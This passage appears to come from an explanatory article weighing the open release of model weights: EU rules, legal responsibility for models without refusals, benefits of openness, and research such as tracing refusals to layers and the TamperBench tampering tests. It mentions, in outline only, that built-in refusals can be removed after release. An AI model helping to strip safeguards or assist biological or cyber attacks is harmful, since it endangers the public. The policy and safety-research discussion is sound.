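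Other rules apply to what people build or do with a model, however little they modify it. AI Forensics describes an EU ban, due to apply from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that are designed to create non-consensual intimate images or that lack reasonable safeguards against producing them. Responsibility for a language model without refusals similarly depends mostly on how it is used, under the Act's rules for AI systems and ordinary criminal law.

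### The case for open release

None of this settles whether developers should publish weights. Tse and colleagues list benefits of open weights that a closed service can't fully match. Users can keep sensitive data in-house and adapt a model to smaller languages that its developer neglected. Security teams can use open models to look for flaws in their own systems without depending on a few large companies. Open release also spreads control over AI beyond those companies and the countries they are based in.

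Open weights also help safety research. Outsiders needed access to the weights to trace refusals to particular layers and to test 21 models in TamperBench. The provider of a closed model can hide such weaknesses or not look for them.

Z.AI has a commercial interest in open release, but it doesn't play down the danger of misuse in its framework. It finds no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases the risk of losing control of AI. It also says that misuse of the largest open models is mostly a concern with well-resourced groups, because those models need so much computing power. This is less reassuring for smaller models, which run on cheap hardware and are becoming more capable.

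The balance of risk and benefit therefore depends on what the model can do. If it knows little that a criminal couldn't easily find elsewhere, losing its refusals adds little danger, and the benefits of openness are a strong reason to publish it. But no built-in defence tested so far would justify relying on refusals after release if the model could give substantial help with a biological or cyber attack.
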